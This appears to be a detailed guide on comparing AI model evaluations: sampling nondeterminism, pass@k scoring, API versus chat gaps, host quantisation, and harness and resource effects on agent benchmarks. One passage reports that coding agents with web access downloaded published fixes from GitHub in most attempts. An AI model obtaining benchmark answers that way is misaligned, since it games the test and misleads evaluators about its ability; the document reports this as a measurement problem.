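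### Why temperature 0 does not give identical answers

Computers round the results when they add numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A host processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers for each request. If two tokens are almost tied for most likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on that choice.

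One changed word can decide whether an agent solves a task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same task, which asked for a change to a class called Paginator. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. In nano-agent, setting the temperature to 0 moved the typical first difference between DeepSWE runs from token 5 to token 56, still very early in the attempt. The researchers ran Qwen and DeepSWE on their own machines, so the problem is not limited to commercial hosts.

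In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) tested five models through APIs on eight tasks, with ten runs each, using settings that should have made the answers repeatable. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave consistent results on every task. They also report a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance, apparently calculated by picking the best or worst of the ten answers to each question. Both figures are maximums, so typical variation was smaller. Atıl and colleagues suggest that the variation may arise because hosts process requests in batches, but they did not establish this.

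Some APIs also accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to repeat the response when the seed stays the same.

### Models that reject sampling settings

Evaluators increasingly can't choose the temperature or top-p. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support custom values for either. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the rest of the family supports them only when reasoning effort is "none", a level that neither Astra nor GPT-6.1 Sol offers. Google (2026) deprecated both settings in July, starting with two Gemini models.

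| Model and access path | What happens to a temperature value |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | unsupported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | supported only with reasoning effort at "none" |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | ignored |
| Claude Sonnet 5 through Anthropic | rejected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter | ignored |

According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter ignores these values, as it used to ignore reasoning effort for some Claude models. Google says future Gemini generations will return an error. Google recommends writing explicit rules into the system instruction for more consistent output, but in a comparison that would replace one uncontrolled setting with another.

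*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) shows how sampling settings can confound a comparison. The researchers asked six models to label 105 invented clinic and office documents with who may read them, then used the labels to make 2,520 access decisions. Each model labelled every document five times. Between 13 and 40 decisions changed across the five rounds for the OpenAI models, and between 96 and 124 for the Anthropic models. But the OpenAI models ran at temperature 0 wherever the API allowed it, while the Anthropic models ran at their default temperatures because Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 don't accept a temperature setting. The gap may come from the models, the sampling settings or both. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts a temperature setting, so running it at both 0 and its default would have helped separate the two effects.

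When only one of two models lets the evaluator set sampling values, it is usually best to run both at their developers' defaults for the main comparison. The evaluator can then rerun the adjustable model at another temperature. If its score changes by less than the gap between the models, the mismatch in settings probably doesn't determine which model scores higher.

### One attempt, several attempts and majority votes

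Because answers vary, an evaluator who collects several attempts at each question can score them in several ways. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the best estimate of it is the average over all the attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ do. If a model gets $c$ of $m$ attempts at a question right, the estimates for that question are

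$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

If a model answers a question correctly in 2 of 5 attempts, there are 10 possible pairs of attempts. Seven pairs contain at least one right answer, so pass@2 is 0.7, and one pair contains two, so pass^2 is 0.1. Each metric's test score is its average over the questions. Majority voting instead grades only the most common answer.

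Suppose model A makes five attempts at each of four questions.

| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | none | right |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 3 | 2 | 3, all different | right |
| 4 | 1 | 4, all the same | wrong |

Model B gets three of the questions right every time and never solves the fourth. The scoring rule then decides which model is ahead.

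| Score | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 55% | 75% | −20 |
| Majority vote of five | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Pass@5 | 100% | 75% | +25 |
| Pass^5 | 25% | 75% | −50 |

Pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 also differ widely in practice. DeepSWE in R2E-Gym, at its suggested temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 in the experiment was 24.9 points, at temperature 0.

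Pass@5 describes what a user gets only if something can pick out the successful attempt, as a good set of tests can for a program. It also suits a safety evaluator, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. Pass^5 is more relevant to an agent that handles refunds with nobody checking its work. A majority vote needs no checker, but it only corrects errors that vary from one attempt to the next. On question 4, A makes the same mistake four times, so the majority answer is also wrong. Thornton and colleagues found little benefit from voting on their labels. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly released between 34 and 57 records in each of five rounds, and 33 under a majority vote. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly released between 46 and 64 per round, and 66 under the vote.

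Whichever score the evaluator chooses, they need to use the same scoring rule and the same number of attempts for both models. Comparing one model's majority vote with another's single attempt is a mistake OpenAI probably made in its first chart for o3.

### Choosing the values and comparing the models

Sampling values, like other settings, should depend on the aim of the comparison. Evaluators should use the product's own values to compare models as deployed, and tuned values to compare models at their best. They should tune the temperature on the score that the report will use, since the best temperature for pass@5 may not be the best for pass@1. Common conditions are harder to define. Equal temperatures are reasonable for a developer who must use one value for every model, but DeepSWE's result suggests that the values each model's developer recommends are a better starting point for judging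 the models themselves.

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the evaluator needs to detect. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% threshold takes about

$$r \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each agent. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that means 9 runs each for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference, the same numbers that Bjarnason and colleagues give. If the evaluator also wants to test several settings, these runs compete with them for the same budget.

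The formula covers only the luck of the runs. It shows whether A beats B on these particular tasks, and a different set of tasks could still favour B. To allow for that, the evaluator should give both models the same items and compare them item by item. Let $d_i$ be A's average score on item $i$ over its runs, minus B's. With $n$ items, an average difference of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of $s_d$ among the differences, the 95% interval is

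$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 500 tasks once. Both solve 250, only A solves 60, only B solves 40, and neither solves the other 150. A scores 62% and B 58%. The paired 95% confidence interval for A's 4-point lead runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks would give an interval from −2.1 to 10.1. Pairing gives a narrower interval because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the difficulty of those tasks cancels out.

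More runs narrow the interval further, up to a point. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, that noise accounts for about half of the variance of the 4-point difference. Five runs of each model would reduce the standard error from 2.0 points to about 1.5, but no number of runs could bring it below 1.4 without more tasks. The evaluator also has to average the runs within each task before calculating the interval, because treating five runs of 500 tasks as 2,500 separate tasks would make the result look more certain than it is.

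## Choosing the access path: API, chat product or outside host

Repeated runs make a score more precise, but only for the access path the evaluator used. The developer's API, its chat product and another company's host may offer a model under the same name but give different results.

### What sits between the user and the model

When someone types a question into a chat product, the company's software selects a version of the model, places hidden instructions before the question and may add remembered details about the user. The model may then search the web before it answers, and filters can block or change the reply. A plain API request skips several of these steps, but the provider still controls the route and the machines. An outside evaluator has only partial control:

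| Layer | What it can change | What an outside evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | which version or variant of the model answers | keep the account type and network the same, but not see the route |
| Hidden instructions | style, caution, length | add copies that circulate online to API requests, though these may be incomplete or out of date |
| Memory | facts about the user and past chats | turn it off, or use new accounts |
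| Tools | web search, running code | turn them off where the product allows it |
| Sampling and effort | how the model draws tokens and how long it works | vary them through the API, where the model allows it |
| Filters | refusals and replaced replies | count refusals, but not inspect the filter |
| Post-processing | formatting, citations | strip these out before marking |

The model version behind a chatbot is especially hard to identify. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that none of seven developers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

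Evaluators mostly use APIs because they are cheaper and easier to automate than a website, so it matters whether API scores carry over to chat products.

### The same questions by two routes

Wang and colleagues tested this on seven systems (two ChatGPT, three Claude and two Gemini). They used 858 questions from six general benchmarks, plus tests of social bias (BBQ), expert knowledge (AA-Omniscience) and sycophancy (AITA). AITA uses forum posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly, each paired with a version that reverses the roles. A model fails if it sides with the writer both times.

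Every system answered every question five times by each route, each time in a new chat with memory off. Once all the browser and API sessions were ready, the software sent the question through all of them within seconds, so an update was unlikely to affect only one route. The same program marked all the replies, and manual marks for 1,280 of them matched the program's 98.7% of the time.

The seven systems scored an average of 3.4 points higher through the API than through chat, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Every system did better through the API, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The table shows the average gap on each benchmark and the correlation between the systems' API and chat rankings, where 1 means the same order.

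| Benchmark | API minus chat, points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 0.07 |
| MMLU | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| WinoGrande | 5.3 | 0.50 |
| AITA | 11.9 | 0.50 |
| HellaSwag | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.5 | 0.96 |
| AA-Omniscience | 3.9 | 0.96 |

The sycophancy test has by far the largest gap. Without it and the bias test, the average gap is about 2.5 points, which is a better estimate of the difference in capability.

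The rank correlations average 0.52, but they are low mainly where the systems scored nearly the same. On MMLU, GPT 5.4 Thinking came second through the API and sixth through the chat product. But with only 96 questions and all seven API scores within 3.4 points of each other, two sets of API runs might also have ranked the systems differently. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the order hardly changed.

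Some of the reversals were between models from one developer. On WinoGrande, which asks what a word in a sentence refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API and trailed it by 0.7 through the chat product. The chat gap is about one question, so that result is effectively a tie, but a buyer who paid extra to use Sonnet in the chat product because of its API lead would have gained nothing on this test. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking led GPT 5.3 Instant by 1.3 points through the API and trailed it by 3.1 in ChatGPT.

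The chat products were also less consistent than the API. Test-retest agreement is the chance that two runs both get a question right or both get it wrong. It averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the chat products. Most of the difference came from ChatGPT, whose two systems were 5.6 and 3.9 points less consistent on the website. The other five systems differed by 1.6 points or less.

### Trying to reproduce the chat scores through the API

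Evaluators could keep using the API if the right settings made it behave like a chat product. Wang and colleagues took system prompts circulating online for five of the systems and added them to the API requests. Agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was no longer clearly different from the chat products' 94.8%.

The prompts did not reproduce the chat products' accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that the average gap between API and chat scores, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The scores in their appendix give smaller gaps, 3.8 and 4.2, but lead to the same conclusion. The prompts often moved API scores on individual benchmarks further from the chat product's. GPT 5.3 Instant's score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, fell from 88.3% to 63.0% with the prompt, although ChatGPT scored 91.3%. On AITA, the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 79.2% to 88.0%,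 although the chat product scored 68.1%. Because the prompts lowered API scores by about 3 points on average, nearly enough to cancel the API's overall lead, an evaluator who looked only at the overall average would have thought that the imitation worked.

Changing the temperature or top-p made no detectable difference in any of eight sweeps, which covered four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. Changing the reasoning effort made a significant difference in one of eight, moving GPT 5.4's HellaSwag score by about 2 points. But each setting had only three runs, on 200 questions or fewer, and these were not the benchmarks with the largest gaps. The sweeps therefore do little to explain why GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% on WinoGrande through the API and 75% in ChatGPT.

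The API and the chat product may also have served different versions of the model, which could explain part of the gap. The study is therefore good evidence that an API score can fail to predict a chat score, but weaker evidence that the chat software makes a model worse. The study could not turn off Gemini's web search, so in both the API and the chat product it asked the model not to search. This instruction should not favour either route, but ordinary users don't write it.

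The comparison between the access gap and a change of model version needs the most caution. Across nine benchmarks, the API scores of GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points, ignoring direction. The standard error was 1.57, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues liken the access gap to downgrading by a full version, but the older model scored higher on eight of the nine benchmarks.

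### Memory and personal history

Turning memory off makes a test cleaner but less like ordinary use. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people ask ChatGPT or Gemini the same questions from their own accounts. Asked which companies to consider, the models recommended Tesla in 93% of plain API calls and 35% of the users' own chats.

Researchers used simulated users to estimate how user context affects capability, placing either old conversations or a user profile before 514 MMLU questions. Scores varied more between ten simulated users than between ten plain runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any plain run. The spread was comparable to the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. The old conversations were picked at random from a public collection, so they may distract a model more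 than a person's own relevant history would. To compare products as people use them, an evaluator could give each one the same few invented histories and report the range of scores.

### Differences in behaviour

The access path can affect how a model treats people as well as how many questions it gets right. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations in which another model played a trusting user with signs of mania, an interest in conspiracies or similar preoccupations. Research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside support. The scores below are the average number of instances per reply, with each instance weighted from 1 to 3 by strength.

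| | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 12.7 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Helpful behaviour | 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved better in the chat product than through the API, while ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse. Helpful behaviour was 2.1 higher in the chat product for ChatGPT-4o and 1.8 lower for ChatGPT-5. With 14 conversations per column, ChatGPT-5's difference could be chance, but the 3.9 gap between the two models' changes is less likely to be, since its standard error is about 1.3. An API test would also have roughly doubled the apparent improvement from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5, with harmful behaviour falling by 10.8 through the API and 5.1 in the chat product.

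Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with those from an August test that used the same opening messages. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by October the balance had reversed. Both tests used the same API model name, which OpenAI said pointed to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT was using. ChatGPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a change in the simulated user probably doesn't explain the reversal.

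Moderation also differs between routes. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini. Each website moderated 18% of replies, compared with 13% for ChatGPT and 9% for Gemini through the API.

Neither of these studies measured capability, but a filter that blocks legitimate questions about chemistry or computer security can lower a capability score. This is another reason to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

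### Silent updates

A silent update is a change in how a deployed model behaves that its provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. It may alter the weights, or only the instructions given to the model, as in Claude Code in April 2026. The API name deepseek-chat covered ten successive releases in nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. An evaluator can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version instead of a general name, but this does not prove which model answered. None of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in its published evaluations. The host Replicate comes closest, because it labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, which lets an evaluator check later that nothing has changed.

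*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to watch APIs for changes. Every hour, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each serving one model on one host, and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing changes, so the researchers compared the averages of 24 requests before and after each point in time.

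In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models, whose weights anyone can download. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. Across all endpoints, the average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If that rate is steady and endpoints change independently, a month-long comparison of ten models has about an even chance of including at least one change.

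The method can detect a single step of further training and also responds to new hardware or software, so an alert doesn't mean that scores have changed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked hosts about suspected changes, two declined to give details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned the probabilities the method needs. On the rest, an evaluator has to repeat some of the test questions to check for changes.

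### Open models on outside hosts

Many companies host the same open models, but not equally well. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, with four runs each and everything else held constant. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the best of 15 hosts and below 40% on the worst, according to the news site The Decoder.

Much of the gap was unrelated to the model's ability. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived, and Epoch AI marked a question wrong if its request still failed after up to three retries. A model that would answer 80% of questions correctly scores 64% if a fifth of its requests fail this way. Other hosts returned empty or unfinished answers, or cut replies off below the token limit they advertised. On Amazon Bedrock, the effort value for gpt-oss 120B never arrived correctly, so a comparison with another host would have mistaken a difference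 in effort for a difference in quality.

Counting failed requests as wrong answers makes sense for comparing hosts, since a customer also gets no answer. But it understates the model's capability, and Epoch AI does not normally do it in its published benchmark results. The simplest solution is to report both the score on completed requests and the share of requests that failed. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a tool that checks whether hosts handle settings correctly, keeps timeouts and rate-limit errors separate in this way. Answers cut off by a token limit don't belong with the failed requests and require a host with a higher limit.

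New models are at a particular disadvantage. Epoch AI found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and that launch bugs usually disappear over time. Evaluators want results in the first few weeks, when hosting problems are most likely to make a new model score below an older one.

The format of the API request can also affect scores. Many hosts accept OpenAI's older ChatCompletions format, which lets an evaluator use one script for every model. But MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between that format and its own. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format.

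An evaluator who uses a routing service should also keep the host constant. OpenRouter's leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond*, takes each model's main score from default routing where that is available and otherwise from one representative host, so two rows can differ in host as well as model.

### Quantisation

Hosts can save money by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it needs fewer chips. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the host has to round the weights. If the nearest available values to a weight of 0.237 are 0.2 and 0.3, the host stores 0.2. Each rounding error is small, but together they can change which token is most likely.

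The damage depends on how far the compression goes and how well the host does it. In August 2025, Willison discussed a chart of one open model's scores on different hosts. The model scored 93.3% on six of the hosts, 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% on CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed models and says they "retain original accuracy". The chart doesn't isolate the effect of compression, since the hosts also ran different software. Some developers also release their weights in low precision, so a host that serves a model that way isn't always departing from the original.

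Only one of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, Together AI, disclosed the precision of each model. For the others, an evaluator has to compare the host with a reference deployment, a copy known to run the official weights correctly:

1. **Set up the reference.** Artificial Analysis (2026) runs the official weights on its own machines and scores each host relative to them, with 100% meaning a match. Without such machines, an evaluator can use the developer's API or its published reference scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives such scores together with the temperature, top-p and token limit behind them.
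2. **Send both the same requests.** Count errors and cut-off replies on each. At two effort levels, check that the number of reasoning tokens changes.
3. **Look for added instructions.** APIs usually report how many tokens the prompt contained. If that number is consistently higher than the evaluator's own count, the host has probably inserted text. *AgentProv* (2026) found extra tokens on five of nine endpoints.
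4. **Compare the scores question by question.** Choose in advance how large a loss would matter. If 10% of questions change between right and wrong, Singh's formula for equivalence tests requires about 1,550 questions to rule out a difference of 2 points.

A quicker method is to test whether the text of the host's replies looks like samples from the reference. A mismatch can have causes other than a compressed or replaced model. In *AgentProv*, one such test rejected all five endpoints with extra tokens and another rejected four, but hidden instructions alone might explain these rejections. *DiFR* (2025) warns that a different chat template, the format that marks where each message begins and ends, can also cause a mismatch.

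Passing is not conclusive either. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier detected quantisation almost perfectly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but did no better than guessing on an 8-billion-parameter one. For comparing capability, the scores matter more than whether the texts match. A compressed model that scores the same as the reference model on the planned benchmark is an acceptable substitute for it on that benchmark, though it may still do worse on longer or harder tasks.

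## Setting up tools, harness and machine resources for agents

An agent works on a machine, so its score depends on that machine and on the harness, the software that connects the model to it. To fix a bug, an agent might read the code, edit a file, run the tests and edit again. At each turn, the harness sends the model its instructions, a description of the tools and the record of earlier turns. The model replies with a request, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record and starts the next turn, until the model submits its work or reaches a limit.

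A question-and-answer test has few of these steps, so an agent test has more settings that can change the result:

| Setting | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Tools | the model fails to call an editing tool it doesn't know |
| Context management | the record outgrows the model's limit, or the harness cuts something the model needed |
| Stopping rules | a cap on turns or tokens ends the attempt early |
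| Time limit | a slow attempt fails even if it was on the right track |
| Memory and disk | the machine kills a program that uses too much |
| Network access | the agent finds the answer online |
| Operating system | the agent has to use commands it knows less well |

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, met several of these problems when they ran seven models in three harnesses. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, never shortens the record of earlier turns, and with Qwen3.8-27B that record exceeded the model's context limit in 11 of 45 attempts at hard tasks. The other two harnesses lost at most one attempt this way.

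Evaluators often change several of these settings together. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded the harness, the environments and the token limits, but it doesn't report how much each change contributed.

### How much the harness matters

Epoch AI considers the harness the biggest single influence on agents' scores. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a larger gap. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a harness called Agentless. Some models often failed to call Epoch AI's tools at all.

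Later studies ran every model in every harness and mostly found smaller gaps. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used command-line tasks, and *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used office and software work with partial credit. The table gives the gaps between harnesses running the same model. The Liu and Han row covers the four models they ran on their larger set of tasks.

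| | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50 | 0–8 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 274 | 5.0–9.5 for nine models, 39.2 for one |
| Liu and Han | 4 | 3 | up to 445 | 0.2–9.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B had the 39-point gap, scoring 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose. Yao and colleagues trace some of its failures to tools it couldn't use properly. In their data, models with higher average scores generally varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76), which fits Epoch AI's view that the harness matters most for weaker models.

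Whether the harness matters more than the model depends on which models a study includes. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. By contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

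The two results conflict less than the ratios make it seem. Shi and colleagues included models as far apart as GPT-5-nano and Claude Opus 4.6, while the three models in the other study were never more than 5 points apart in the same harness. Variance also squares differences, so a variance ratio of 7.8 is a standard deviation ratio of 2.8. The second study found that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but three equally good models would produce 4.5 reversals on average by chance. The harness therefore matters much more to a buyer choosing between close rivals than to one comparing a leading model with a small one.

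Several of these figures come from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems in training. A model that has memorized a fix depends less on its tools, so the choice of harness could affect scores more on new tasks.

### Sample size and the choice of harness

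With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points. The largest gap Vats and Golev found was 8 points, between Goose and OpenCode on MiniMax M2.5, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. With so few tasks, the study can't establish whether the harness has a large effect.

Liu and Han calculated that a test on their 45 hard tasks would detect a true gap of 13 points only about half the time, while a test on their 445 tasks would detect a gap of about 5 points four times out of five. They also reran the same model in the same harness, which most earlier studies had not done. A rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hard tasks, as did a change of harness, while a change of model changed 26%.

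The gap between the best and worst harness also tends to grow with the number of harnesses compared. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, seven identical harnesses run once each would still show an average gap of about 4 points. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of the 5.0–9.5 point gap they reported is due to chance.

Some harness effects are too large to be luck, but they don't carry over between models. On Liu and Han's larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, although the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

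The Qwen result may come from one setting. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the output limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. On the 73 tasks where this had happened, Liu and Han ran OpenCode twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 of 146 runs with the old limit to 99 of 146 with the higher one, which is suggestive but could be chance.

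How researchers connect a harness to the benchmark can matter more than the harness itself. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, which makes the comparison cleaner but removes one way the products differ.

### Does one harness use forty times as many tokens?

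Vats and Golev found a much larger difference in tokens than in scores. For each task solved with Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens and OpenCode about 1.15 million, 41 times as many. The ratio was 42 for MiniMax M2.5.

Goose's token count is suspiciously low. Goose solved 48% of the tasks and took 18 turns per attempt, which works out to only about 750 tokens per turn. But each turn normally resends the instructions, tool descriptions and earlier record. In Liu and Han's study, the instructions and tool descriptions alone took up 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, the simplest harness, and 16,600 in Claude Code. Goose reports only a total, which may leave out the resent text. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently, but they consider the ratio robust.

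Other evidence points to much smaller differences. In the same study, OpenCode used 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands, with tokens counted the same way for both. Using different tasks and models, Yao and colleagues found that OpenCode used 1.3 times as many tokens as Goose but cost slightly less. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5. Harness choice can clearly affect cost, but the factor of forty needs to be confirmed against the provider's billing records.

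### Time limits and slow harnesses

A harness can also score badly because it is slow. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) compared OpenAI's coding tool Codex with Terminus-2, a general harness built for Terminal-Bench. Under the standard time limits, Codex led by about 20 points with GPT-5.4 and by 30 with GPT-5.4 mini. With up to 32 times as long, most of the gap with GPT-5.4 disappeared, and the gap with GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points.

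Shi and colleagues suggest that Terminus-2 is also weak because it moves from planning to execution to completion with no built-in step for checking and correcting its work. That may explain part of the remaining gap, but if it were the main problem, extra time would not have helped so much.

More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, though the two harnesses ran different models. A time limit also makes the score depend on the model's host, since a slow API leaves the agent time for fewer turns. Failing a slow agent is reasonable if the user needs a fix within ten minutes, but the score tells little to someone who can leave the agent running overnight.

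### Anthropic's experiment with machine resources

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, started from a mismatch between the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were also failing because of machine errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how the two systems enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processor limits. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the recommended amount and killed it as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end an attempt. The leaderboard's system let containers temporarily exceed the limits.

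Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount to no limit. It kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same.

| Resources | Machine errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline |

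Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Scores barely moved because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so preventing crashes can't account for all of the rise. With more memory, the agent could install large software libraries or run demanding tests, which let it solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

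The task bn-fit-modify shows how a memory limit can favour one model's habits. The agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python libraries for data analysis. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

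Suppose that 4 of 100 tasks are like this one, and that model A installs the libraries while B doesn't. On the other 96 tasks, A solves 58 and B solves 56. Under tight limits, A fails the 4 tasks and B solves them, so B wins 60 to 58. Both models solve them under generous limits, and A wins 62 to 60. The ranking therefore depends on the limits even if both models run on identical machines.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and raising the memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. Success rates also seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the API slows down when traffic is heavy, but Anthropic did not measure this.

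Anthropic advises readers to distrust leaderboard leads below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it is based mostly on tests of Claude models on one benchmark. Scores varied by 6 points across the full range of resources tested, so a lead of 4 or 5 points could also come from a bigger machine if the set-ups are undocumented. A small lead can also be due to chance, even when the machines match.

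### How Terminal-Bench set its limits

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify, for each task, both the resources guaranteed to a container and a higher limit at which the system kills it. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in usage, but not so wide that scores at the two levels differ by more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met these criteria.

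In a small trial, the difference between scores at two resource levels can fall within noise just because the sample is small. Anthropic's scores still varied by just under 2 points across the moderate range. An equivalence test, with the margin chosen in advance, would be a safer way to show that two levels give similar scores.

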